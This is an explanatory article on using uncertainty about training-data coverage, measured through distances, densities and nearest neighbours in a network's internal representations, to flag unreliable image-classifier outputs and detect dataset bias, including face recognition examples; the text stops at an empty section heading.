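# Using uncertainty about training-data coverage to flag unreliable model outputs and detect dataset bias

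## Confidence, training data and dataset bias: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model's outputs are generally most reliable for inputs that resemble its training examples. Coverage uncertainty is doubt about an output that arises because few or no training examples resemble the input. Researchers estimate it from the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers computed at one of the model's layers before the final answer. If that list is unlike the lists computed for the training data, few training examples may support the output. This measurement can flag individual outputs as unreliable. It can also identify groups of people whose images differ from the training data unusually often, which may mean that the dataset contains too few images of them.

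Both uses appear in an early paper, Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), which discusses two failures. In a fatal crash in 2016, a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. In the other case, an image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal argued that better decisions might have followed if the two systems had assigned high uncertainty to these outputs. They give no evidence that the classifier's training data held too few photographs of Black people, though that is a reasonable guess.

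### From an image to a probability

An image classifier is usually a deep neural network, a chain of functions that researchers call layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network with $l$ layers as

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(f_{l-2}(\dots f_0(x)))$$

where $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers and transforms them, so every layer yields its own representation of the image. Early layers typically respond to shapes and colours, later ones to parts of objects. Adjustable numbers, the weights, control each transformation. They start out random. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, measures the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it, many times over.

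The representations therefore depend on the task as well as on the images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes a trained network as a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish the training classes. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have similar representations if they differ only in ways that never helped with the task.

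The last step turns the representation into one score per class, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and then into probabilities by the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a photograph of a cat gets the scores 7, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 1096.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 1106.7. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 99.1% cat, 0.7% dog and 0.2% horse.

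If the same network is given a photograph of a teapot, which is not one of its classes, the three probabilities must still sum to 1. Suppose the scores are −3, −8 and −9, each ten lower than before. The common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels from the fraction, and the result is again 99.1% cat. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so it discards any information about the teapot that their low overall level might have carried. These scores are made up, and a teapot won't necessarily produce a large gap, but the formula doesn't prevent one.

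Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a worst-case result for ReLU networks, a very common family. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger factors makes the network's top probability approach 100%. This happens because a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows with the factor. The result does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

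Their measurements on real images are less dramatic but probably more informative. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average top probability of 94.9% on new pictures from the same set. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs, but not nearly enough, averaging 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise.

Pearce and colleagues tested how well that fall in confidence identifies unfamiliar images. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99% across datasets and network designs, and methods built specifically to capture uncertainty typically improved on it by only 1% to 5%. They found that failures came less from runaway extrapolation of the kind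 in the ReLU theorem than from overlap between the network's final-layer representations of unfamiliar and familiar images. This overlap also affects coverage scores computed from the same representations.

This overconfidence comes from the standard classifier design, but researchers can reduce it. When Hein and colleagues added a training penalty for high confidence on and around noise images, average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers. It was still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose images are much more similar to CIFAR-10's. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, then built a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of low confidence far from the training data. Ordinary classifiers have no such guarantee, and good ones are now generally extremely confident. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for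 its CIFAR-10 model. Even so, the top softmax probability remains a standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, according to *VOLTA* (2026).

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Papernot and McDaniel observe that a classifier may split its probability evenly between two labels either because the training data contained nothing similar to the input or because the input itself is ambiguous. The first case is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and the second is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty both times, but they could look up the word in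 a dictionary, whereas no further information would settle the coin toss.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses roughly this working definition: epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and falls once that input is added and the model is updated. Aleatoric uncertainty does not change when the input is added.

Two photographs show why one confidence number cannot do both jobs. Imagine a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling.

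- The first photograph is a blurred face of a familiar kind. Thousands of similar people appear in the training set, but the mouth is a smear. More training images of such people will not help. A sharper photograph will.
- The second is a sharp face of an unfamiliar kind, say of an age group that the training set barely includes. A sharper photograph changes nothing, and more training images of such faces would probably help.

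The model will tend to split its confidence about 55% to 45% on the blurred face. Its confidence in its top answer for the unfamiliar face might be 55% or 99%. An operator who rejects every output below 80% catches the blurred face but may well miss the unfamiliar one.

Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some clear and some deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The spread of the softmax probabilities was reliably high for ambiguous digits. For clothing it ranged from low to high, and it differed between networks trained on the same data. These results are compatible with the respectable AUROC figures from Pearce and colleagues, who used standard datasets in which almost every training image is clear. With such datasets, low confidence usually means that an image is unfamiliar. When the data include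 ambiguous images, low confidence can also mean that the image is ambiguous.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than the two photographs suggest. If the training set contains only sharp portraits, the blurred face is unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. Methods can also confuse the two cases. Mukhoti and colleagues note that one earlier distance-based method gives an ambiguous digit a score much like that of an unfamiliar input, because the digit lies between two class centres and far from both. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature and separate when they record a second. The extra feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a richer description needs more data to learn from.

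*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that researchers had defined epistemic uncertainty by density, by information and by variance, which are different quantities. It also argued that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for what people want from the division. In much of the field, epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about the model's weights, which need not track how unfamiliar an input is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) points out that in a classical Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, a new input leaves that distribution unchanged however far it lies from the training data.

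Coverage uncertainty is the part of epistemic uncertainty that concerns only whether the training data contain enough examples near a given input. It excludes, for instance, the possibility that the family of functions was a bad choice for the task, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count as epistemic. Distances and densities in representation space are the usual measures of coverage uncertainty.

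### Kinds of dataset bias

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the population or task the model serves. This excludes random noise, which tends to average out in a large dataset. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a software toolkit for inspecting datasets, separates bias from coverage and warns against judging either by dataset size. A hundred thousand images taken in one place on one afternoon may cover the conditions in which the model will be used far worse than five thousand taken at deliberately varied times and places.

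Coverage scores are best suited to under-representation, the kind of dataset bias in which a group has too few examples, or too uniform ones, so its part of representation space is thinly populated. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats separately the extreme case in which an attribute is missing from training but appears in use, where the region may be empty. However, a group with a small share of the data does not necessarily occupy a sparse region. One per cent of ten million photographs is still a hundred thousand, so a group can fall well short of its share of the population while any new member still has plenty of near neighbours.

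Labels can be wrong or skewed even where the training data has no gaps in coverage. Suppose annotators marked the same neutral expression as "angry" more often on the faces of one group. If the dataset contains many images of that group, a new face from it looks typical. The model still reproduces the annotators' bias, and a coverage score based only on the inputs can't detect the problem.

Misleading correlations fall somewhere between. A feature accompanies a label in the training data but not when the model is used, and the model learns the feature as a shortcut. DataEval gives the well-known example of classifiers that recognise cows by detecting grass. Cows and grass are both common in such a dataset, but exceptions such as a cow on a beach are rare. Yang and colleagues give counts for two standard benchmark datasets that show how rare exceptions can be. In Waterbirds, where the background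 mostly matches the type of bird, the smallest combination of bird and background has 56 of 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the smallest combination of hair colour and gender makes up 0.9%.

In principle, a misleading correlation does leave a sparse region in the training data, where the exceptions to it lie, but a coverage score may not find that region. A network that has learned to rely on the background may give a waterbird on land almost the same representation as the landbirds. Because landbirds are plentiful in the training data, the waterbird would then get a high coverage score, and the score would not flag the error.

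### Four tasks with faces

"Facial recognition" can refer to several tasks, and a result about one often does not apply to another. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Attribute classification assigns a label such as gender or an age band. Verification compares an image with one known person's image, as when a traveller is checked against their passport photo. Identification searches a database for the person in an image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests verification and identification separately from age estimation and gender classification.

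An attribute classifier can be a softmax classifier like the one described above. Verification usually works differently, because most of the people it compares were not in the training data and have no class of their own. The network computes a representation of each of the two images, and the system calculates a similarity score between the representations. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports that the images show the same person.

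A false match, or false positive, occurs when a system judges that images of two different people show the same person. A false non-match, or false negative, occurs when it fails to match two images of one person. Because there are two kinds of error, accuracy cannot be a single percentage, as Patrick Grother, who runs the NIST tests, told the trade magazine GCN (2018). Raising the threshold for a match moves the false match rate towards 0 but the false non-match rate towards 1. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each one's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, and then measures the false non-matches. Error rates can still differ between groups in ways that a single overall rate does not show.

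A coverage score describes one image at a time, but a false match involves two. Showing that a face is unfamiliar to the model therefore does not by itself show that the model will confuse it with another face.

Searching a larger database creates more opportunities for error. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat verification as a search of a database with one entry. If a system instead compares a stranger's photograph with 100,000 entries at a false match rate of one in 100,000, on average one entry will match wrongly. If the comparisons were independent, about 63% of such searches would return at least one wrong person. Some search systems do not work by repeated one-to-one comparison, so NIST measures their error rates in separate tests.

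An operator can also set the threshold to zero. The system then returns a list of the most similar candidates whether or not the person is in the database, and a human examiner has to decide whether any of them match. NIST (2019) classes this use as investigation. A wrong name can do serious harm once the police act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had involved a face recognition misidentification.

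## Measuring how typical an internal representation is

Coverage scores usually rest on the hypothesis that familiar inputs concentrate in a "typical" region of representation space and that unfamiliar inputs tend to fall farther from it. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe this hypothesis in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Distance, density and typicality are different quantities, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions they can give very different results for the same input.

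### Distance, density and typicality

Let $z$ be a representation made up of $d$ numbers. Its ordinary (Euclidean) distance from a reference point $a$ is

$$\|z-a\| = \sqrt{(z_1-a_1)^2 + \dots + (z_d-a_d)^2}$$

The typicality score depends on the choice of reference point, which could be the average of a class, a particular training example or the centre of the whole dataset.

The density $p(z)$ measures how concentrated probability is around $z$. The chance that a random draw lands in a very small region around $z$ is about $p(z)$ times the region's volume.

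A point $z$ is typical of a distribution if it resembles ordinary draws from it. One way to define this precisely is to compare $\log p(z)$ with the average log density of draws from the distribution. The point is typical if the two are close, so it can be atypical because its density is too high as well as too low.

The standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how this happens. Each of the 1,000 coordinates is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density is

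$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-500}\, e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$$

The density is highest at the origin, where every coordinate is 0, but a draw has practically no chance of landing near it, because all 1,000 coordinates would have to be close to 0 at once. A draw's squared distance from the origin is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so its distance is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Roughly 95% of draws lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times higher than at those distances, but there is so much more space farther out that nearly all draws land there.

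Müller and Hein (2025) prove a general version in *Mahalanobis++*. The lengths of draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ should concentrate around $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2}$, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. With a mean of 0 and 1,000 variances of 1, the formula gives 31.6 again.

Distances to individual examples have the same problem. Two independent draws from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian are about 44.7 apart, so the origin is closer to almost every draw than the draws are to each other. Any score that rejects only low densities or large distances will therefore rate the origin as extremely well covered. All three standard scores are one-sided in this way. This is often harmless because unfamiliar inputs mostly fall outside the training data rather than in the middle of it, but there are exceptions.

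### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a finished classifier and run all its training images through it once more. They average the representations of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how widely representations spread around their class means in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new representation from class $c$ is

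$$d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

and the score is the smallest of these values over all classes. Most papers leave out the square root, which makes no difference to the ranking.

Suppose a class has mean (0, 0), with variance 4 in the first direction, variance 1 in the second and no correlation between them. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at Euclidean distance 4 from the mean. For (4, 0), the squared Mahalanobis distance is $4^2/4 = 4$, so the distance is 2. For (0, 4), it is $4^2/1 = 16$, so the distance is 4. Mahalanobis distance measures deviation from the mean in standard deviations, so the same deviation is more unusual in a direction where the training examples vary less.

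If every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the log density of an input under a class would be a constant minus half the distance $d_c(z)$, so ranking inputs by distance to the nearest class would be the same as ranking them by density under that class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that it leads to exactly the softmax formula for class probabilities. But a softmax classifier can also have representations of many other shapes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test for normality on a network's representations, and every class failed it.

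Mahalanobis distance was only partly responsible for the good original results. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images. At that setting, softmax confidence flagged 32% of house-number photographs as unfamiliar, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%. The rate reached 96% when they also shifted each image's pixels slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it, and combined the scores from several layers using learned weights.

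Mahalanobis distance can also be unreliable when the training data barely vary in some direction. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) explains that Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening, a transformation that removes correlations and divides each direction by its standard deviation. When that standard deviation is close to 0, the division magnifies any noise. This is likely when someone applies a large general-purpose model to a narrow dataset that uses only some of the model's features. *ReMaD* keeps only the directions that account for 95% or 99% of the variance. In tests on three models trained to match images with captions, across four datasets, with separate averages for similar and dissimilar unfamiliar images, this method beat both ordinary and Mahalanobis distance in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

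### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

Sun and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the classes. They take the representation from the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and divide it by its own length, so that only its direction remains. They do the same for all the training images. The score is the distance from the new point $z$ to the $k$-th closest training point $z_{(k)}$:

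$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

This is a rough density estimate in disguise. If $k$ of $n$ training points lie within a distance $r_k$, the local density is about

$$\hat p(z) \approx \frac{k}{n\,V(r_k)}$$

where $V(r_k)$ is the volume of the surrounding region. A short distance means a small volume and a high density.

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Using a $k$ above 1 prevents a single stray or mislabelled example from making an input look familiar. But a large $k$ can make a small group look poorly covered, even if its members are very similar to each other. If a dataset contains 500 images of a group and $k$ is 1,000, at least half of the neighbours must come from outside the group. A researcher looking for small under-represented groups therefore needs to know which $k$ produced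 the scores.

The obvious drawback is storage, since the method compares each input with the training set itself. Sun and colleagues got nearly the same results when they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet representations and reduced $k$ to 10. The share of unfamiliar images accepted changed from 54.7% to 54.3%. That is an average over large test sets, and it may not hold for rare groups, because a 1% sample of a group of 500 images contains about five.

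### Density under a Gaussian mixture

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a separate Gaussian to each class and adds them up:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$, and each class has its own mean and its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$. The fit needs only one pass through the training set. A low $q(z)$ indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The software library *probly (2026)* implements the score as the negative logarithm of $q(z)$.

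Mukhoti and colleagues also change how the network is trained, adding shortcut connections between layers and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They aim to give different inputs different representations, a condition discussed in a later section. At distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, the density reached an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for the spread of the softmax probabilities and 97.7% for a group of five networks, which takes about five times as much computation to run.

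They also tested more directly whether low density means missing training data. Starting from 20 labelled digits, they repeatedly added the five lowest-density images from a large pool and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled images, compared with 245 when they chose images by softmax uncertainty. So the low-density images were generally ones the training set lacked.

Density scores tend to be lower for more varied classes. If two classes are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 in every direction, an ordinary member of the more varied class has a log density about 69 lower than an ordinary member of the other. A detector that uses one threshold for both will flag the varied class far more often, even if the classes have equally many training images. This is partly reasonable, because the same number of examples covers a larger region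 more thinly. But it would be wrong to conclude that the varied class has too few images compared with the other.

The three scores need very different amounts of storage. The table gives rough counts of stored numbers for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, 10 classes and 512 numbers per representation, and for ImageNet, with 2,048 numbers per representation.

| Score | What must be stored | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
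|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means, one covariance matrix | 0.27 million | 6.2 million |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Every training representation | 26 million | 2.6 billion |
| Gaussian mixture | Class means and shares, one covariance matrix per class | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |

The mixture is compact with ten classes but becomes very large with a thousand. It is also hard to fit at that scale, because about 1,300 images per class can't determine a full covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions. Müller and Hein write that attempts to add such mixtures to already trained ImageNet classifiers have so far failed. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their own ImageNet networks, but even with their better designs, the density reached an AUROC of only 59% to 63% on a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar images.

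Running time is less of an obstacle. In the ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues, the network alone took about 7 milliseconds per image. Searching the full set of neighbours raised this to 10, and Mahalanobis distance raised it to 36, though these timings depend heavily on the implementation. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that neighbour search also requires maintaining an index as the data change. As a compromise, they group the training images into clusters and store only the lowest and highest value of each monitored number in each cluster.

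### Setting a threshold and judging the result

Flagging unusual inputs requires a threshold on the score, which engineers usually set using only familiar data. For example, an engineer might compute the distances for 2,000 held-out images from the same source as the training data, sort them from smallest to largest and use the 1,900th value as the threshold. The detector then accepts 95% of those images and flags the other 100. The images have to be held out because a network's representations usually fit its training examples better than new ones. If the score is the distance to the nearest training image, a training image would always score 0, because its nearest match is itself.

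At this threshold, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar inputs, but researchers can't tell from the threshold how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. To measure that, they need a test set of unfamiliar inputs, and they usually report two numbers.

- **False positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95)** is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that gets through. This has nothing to do with a false match in face verification.
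- **AUROC**, the chance that a random familiar input looks more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, covers all thresholds at once. As the threshold moves, the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts trace out a curve, and AUROC is also the area under it.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank two methods differently. Sun and colleagues compared their neighbour distance with the energy score on ImageNet with ordinary training. The energy score is the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where the $z_k$ are the class scores, and it keeps their overall level, which softmax discards. The neighbour distance had the better FPR95 (54.7% against 58.4%) but the worse AUROC (84.4% against 86.2%).

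Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 25%, which would be a very good result on ImageNet. The detector flags 75 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and about 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 13% of its flags are correct.

Both metrics also leave out inputs that never receive a score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark for object detectors, which have to find an object before it can be scored. A detector trained on driving scenes made no predictions on 59% of the images in one test set, and the objects it missed could not lower its AUROC. A face system that begins with face detection has the same gap, because a face that the detector misses has no representation and so will not be flagged as poorly covered.

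### How the scores compare

The results of comparisons between the scores have changed over the years, largely because of whether representations are normalised, meaning divided by their length. Sun and colleagues found neighbour distance better than Mahalanobis distance, with an average FPR95 of 29% against 38% on CIFAR-10 and 55% against 87% on ImageNet. But they normalised representations before measuring neighbour distances, whereas the standard Mahalanobis score uses the original lengths. In a separate test on ImageNet, leaving out normalisation worsened their own method's FPR95 by 61 points.

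Müller and Hein applied the same step to Mahalanobis distance. They wanted to explain why, with Mahalanobis distance, an ImageNet model with 87.1% accuracy failed to flag 58% of a set of unfamiliar images, while a model with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31%. The first model's representations varied a lot in length, both within and between classes, whereas the lengths would hardly vary if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance. Length also affected the score, making images with long representations look unfamiliar and images with short ones look familiar, whether or not they came from the training distribution.

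Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme example. They cause little activity in the network, so their representations are short, and the detector often accepts them. Like the origin in the Gaussian example, they get a good score without resembling any ordinary draw. Mahalanobis distance failed between 5 and 14 of 17 simple tests with artificial images, depending on the model, but failed none after normalisation.

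Normalisation helped on 41 of the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested. It reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The average was 48.9% for neighbour distance and 52.7% for softmax confidence. In two of the three exceptions, the lengths of the model's representations already varied about as little as the Gaussian assumption requires.

When the detector flagged 5% of familiar test images for the puzzling model, those images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With a perfect fit, they would have been spread evenly over all the classes. Normalisation raised the number of classes to 728. Some classes therefore looked atypical because a shared covariance matrix described them badly, a fault in the score that could be mistaken for bias in the dataset.

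Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a further term to the normalised distance. A familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary widely. An unfamiliar image is more often moderately far from everything. Their score, for which higher means more familiar, is

$$S(z) = -\min_c d_c(z) + \alpha\, \operatorname{Var}_c[d_c(z)]$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_c$ is the variance across classes and $\alpha$ sets its weight. They tested it on OpenOOD, a standard collection of datasets for such comparisons. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent, and the ImageNet figures are averages over three network designs.

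| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 66.4 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 | 83.4 / 63.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.8 / 47.4 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

Normalisation gives a large gain, and the variance term adds little. Variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 60% on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon also chose $\alpha$ using a validation set of unfamiliar images, which an operator may not have.

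Average results don't show how much performance varies with the kind of unfamiliar image. MahaVar accepted 16% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but 76% of those from SSB-hard, a set that the benchmark classes as close to ImageNet. For a face model, a face from a group that the training data covers poorly is probably more like the SSB-hard images, because it still resembles the faces in the training data. None of these comparisons used a face recognition model.

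### Choices that change the ranking

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores on four image datasets, with several training methods and two main kinds of network. These were convolutional networks trained from scratch and vision transformers, a newer design, pretrained on other data. The scores include both versions of Mahalanobis distance, but not plain neighbour distance or the Gaussian mixture. They are ranked by the risk of an undetected error, averaged over all thresholds.

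No score was best in every setting. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the raw class scores, such as energy, did best when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive as the images became less similar. On the transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of a representation lies outside the main directions of the training data. Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard the directions outside the main ones as noise, so whether those directions contain noise or useful information seems to depend on the model. Normalised Mahalanobis distance outperformed the original version in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers. It rarely reached the top group on these small datasets, but on ImageNet it was the best score more often than any other.

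The training method can reverse the ranking of two detection methods even when the network design stays the same. Müller and Hein's 44 models include two versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. With ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 49.5% and neighbour distance 67.8%. The other version had supervised contrastive training, which pulls representations of the same class together. In that version, neighbour distance improved to 47.0% and Mahalanobis distance worsened to 95.5%, about what a detector would get by ignoring the image. Normalising the lengths of the representations lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%.

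The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the final layer did, though this depended on the images. Sun and colleagues found that the penultimate layer worked better than the small extra layer that contrastive training adds after it. An image can therefore be atypical at one layer and ordinary at another, so a report that a face is "atypical" is incomplete without the model, the layer and the score.

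Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a model from the geometry of its training representations alone. This worked between two families of convolutional network, where the gap to the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller with their shortlist of scores than with the strongest single score. On ImageNet models and on transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as theirs. For now, an operator choosing a score for a particular face model has to test the candidates on that model, using examples of the unfamiliar faces it is likely to be given.

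## Checking a prediction against its nearest training examples

Distances and densities measure how close an input lies to the training data, but not whether the nearby examples support the model's answer. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, checks this using the labels of those examples. If a network labels an image "panda" but most of the training images with similar representations are school buses, the label is suspect. A person can also look at the neighbours to see what the network treats as similar, as Papernot and McDaniel did to examine a case of apparent racial bias.

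### From neighbours to credibility

The method works with any trained classifier and leaves its weights alone. It runs every training image through the network once more and stores the representations from all the layers. For a new image, it finds the $k$ training images at each layer whose representations point in the most similar direction, and collects their labels. For each candidate label $j$, it then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity of image $x$ with label $j$:

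$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} |\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}|$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of $k$ neighbour labels at layer $\lambda$.

The search takes a lot of computation because early layers can output tens of thousands of numbers per image. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar representations in the same bucket, so the search only compares the new image with a short list of candidates.

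A count is hard to interpret by itself. Early layers respond to shapes and colours, so even an ordinary image can have neighbours from several classes there. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours had fewer different labels at higher layers. To establish which counts are normal, the method uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled images from the same source as the training data that played no part in training. It computes the nonconformity of each calibration image with its true label. If $A$ is the collection of these counts, the p-value of label $j$ for a new image is the share of them that are at least as large as the new image's count:

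$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility. Credibility is therefore the share of calibration images whose true labels had no more support among their neighbours than this prediction has. The method also reports a confidence, defined as 1 minus the second-largest p-value, which is not the same as softmax confidence.

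Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5, so an image has 15 neighbours. Fourteen are pandas and one is a school bus. The nonconformity is 1 for "panda" and 14 for "bus". Suppose also that 60 out of 100 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 1, and only one has a nonconformity of at least 14. The p-values are then 0.60 for "panda" and 0.01 for "bus". The method predicts "panda" with a credibility of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.99.

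A credibility of 0.60 means that 40 of the 100 calibration images had even better support, because all their neighbours agreed with their true labels. It does not mean the prediction has a 60% chance of being right. Ordinary images can have credibilities almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and only a very low value is a warning.

### High confidence with low credibility

Suppose another image has eight panda neighbours and seven bus neighbours. Its nonconformity is 7 for "panda" and 8 for "bus". If three of the calibration images have a count of at least 7 and two have a count of at least 8, the credibility is 0.03 and the confidence is 0.98. The confidence is nearly as high as before, even though the neighbours are almost evenly split, because it depends only on how implausible the runner-up is. Compared with the calibration set, "bus" is very implausible, and "panda" is almost as implausible.

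Low credibility guarantees high confidence. Credibility is the largest p-value, and confidence is 1 minus the second-largest. The second-largest can't exceed the largest, so confidence is always at least 1 minus credibility. An operator who looked only at confidence would be reassured by the inputs that the training data support least. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs and built their evaluation around credibility.

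*Discrimination between Alternative Herbal Medicines from Different Categories with the Electronic Nose* applied a similar nearest-neighbour method to sensor readings. Of five predictions picked at random, two were wrong, and both had high confidence and low credibility.

Credibility is an imperfect coverage score. An ambiguous image can have neighbours with mixed labels even in a region full of training examples, so low credibility doesn't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. The method also counts the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbours without considering how far away they are. If a teapot's 15 nearest neighbours are all cats, its nonconformity with "cat" is 0 and its credibility is 1, the highest possible value. Measuring the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example might well reveal that the teapot is far from the training data.

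The same thing can happen with a group of people. A smile classifier's training data might include very few elderly faces. The nearest neighbours of a new elderly face may then be mostly middle-aged, but if they are all smiling, "smiling" still gets a high credibility.

### What calibration guarantees

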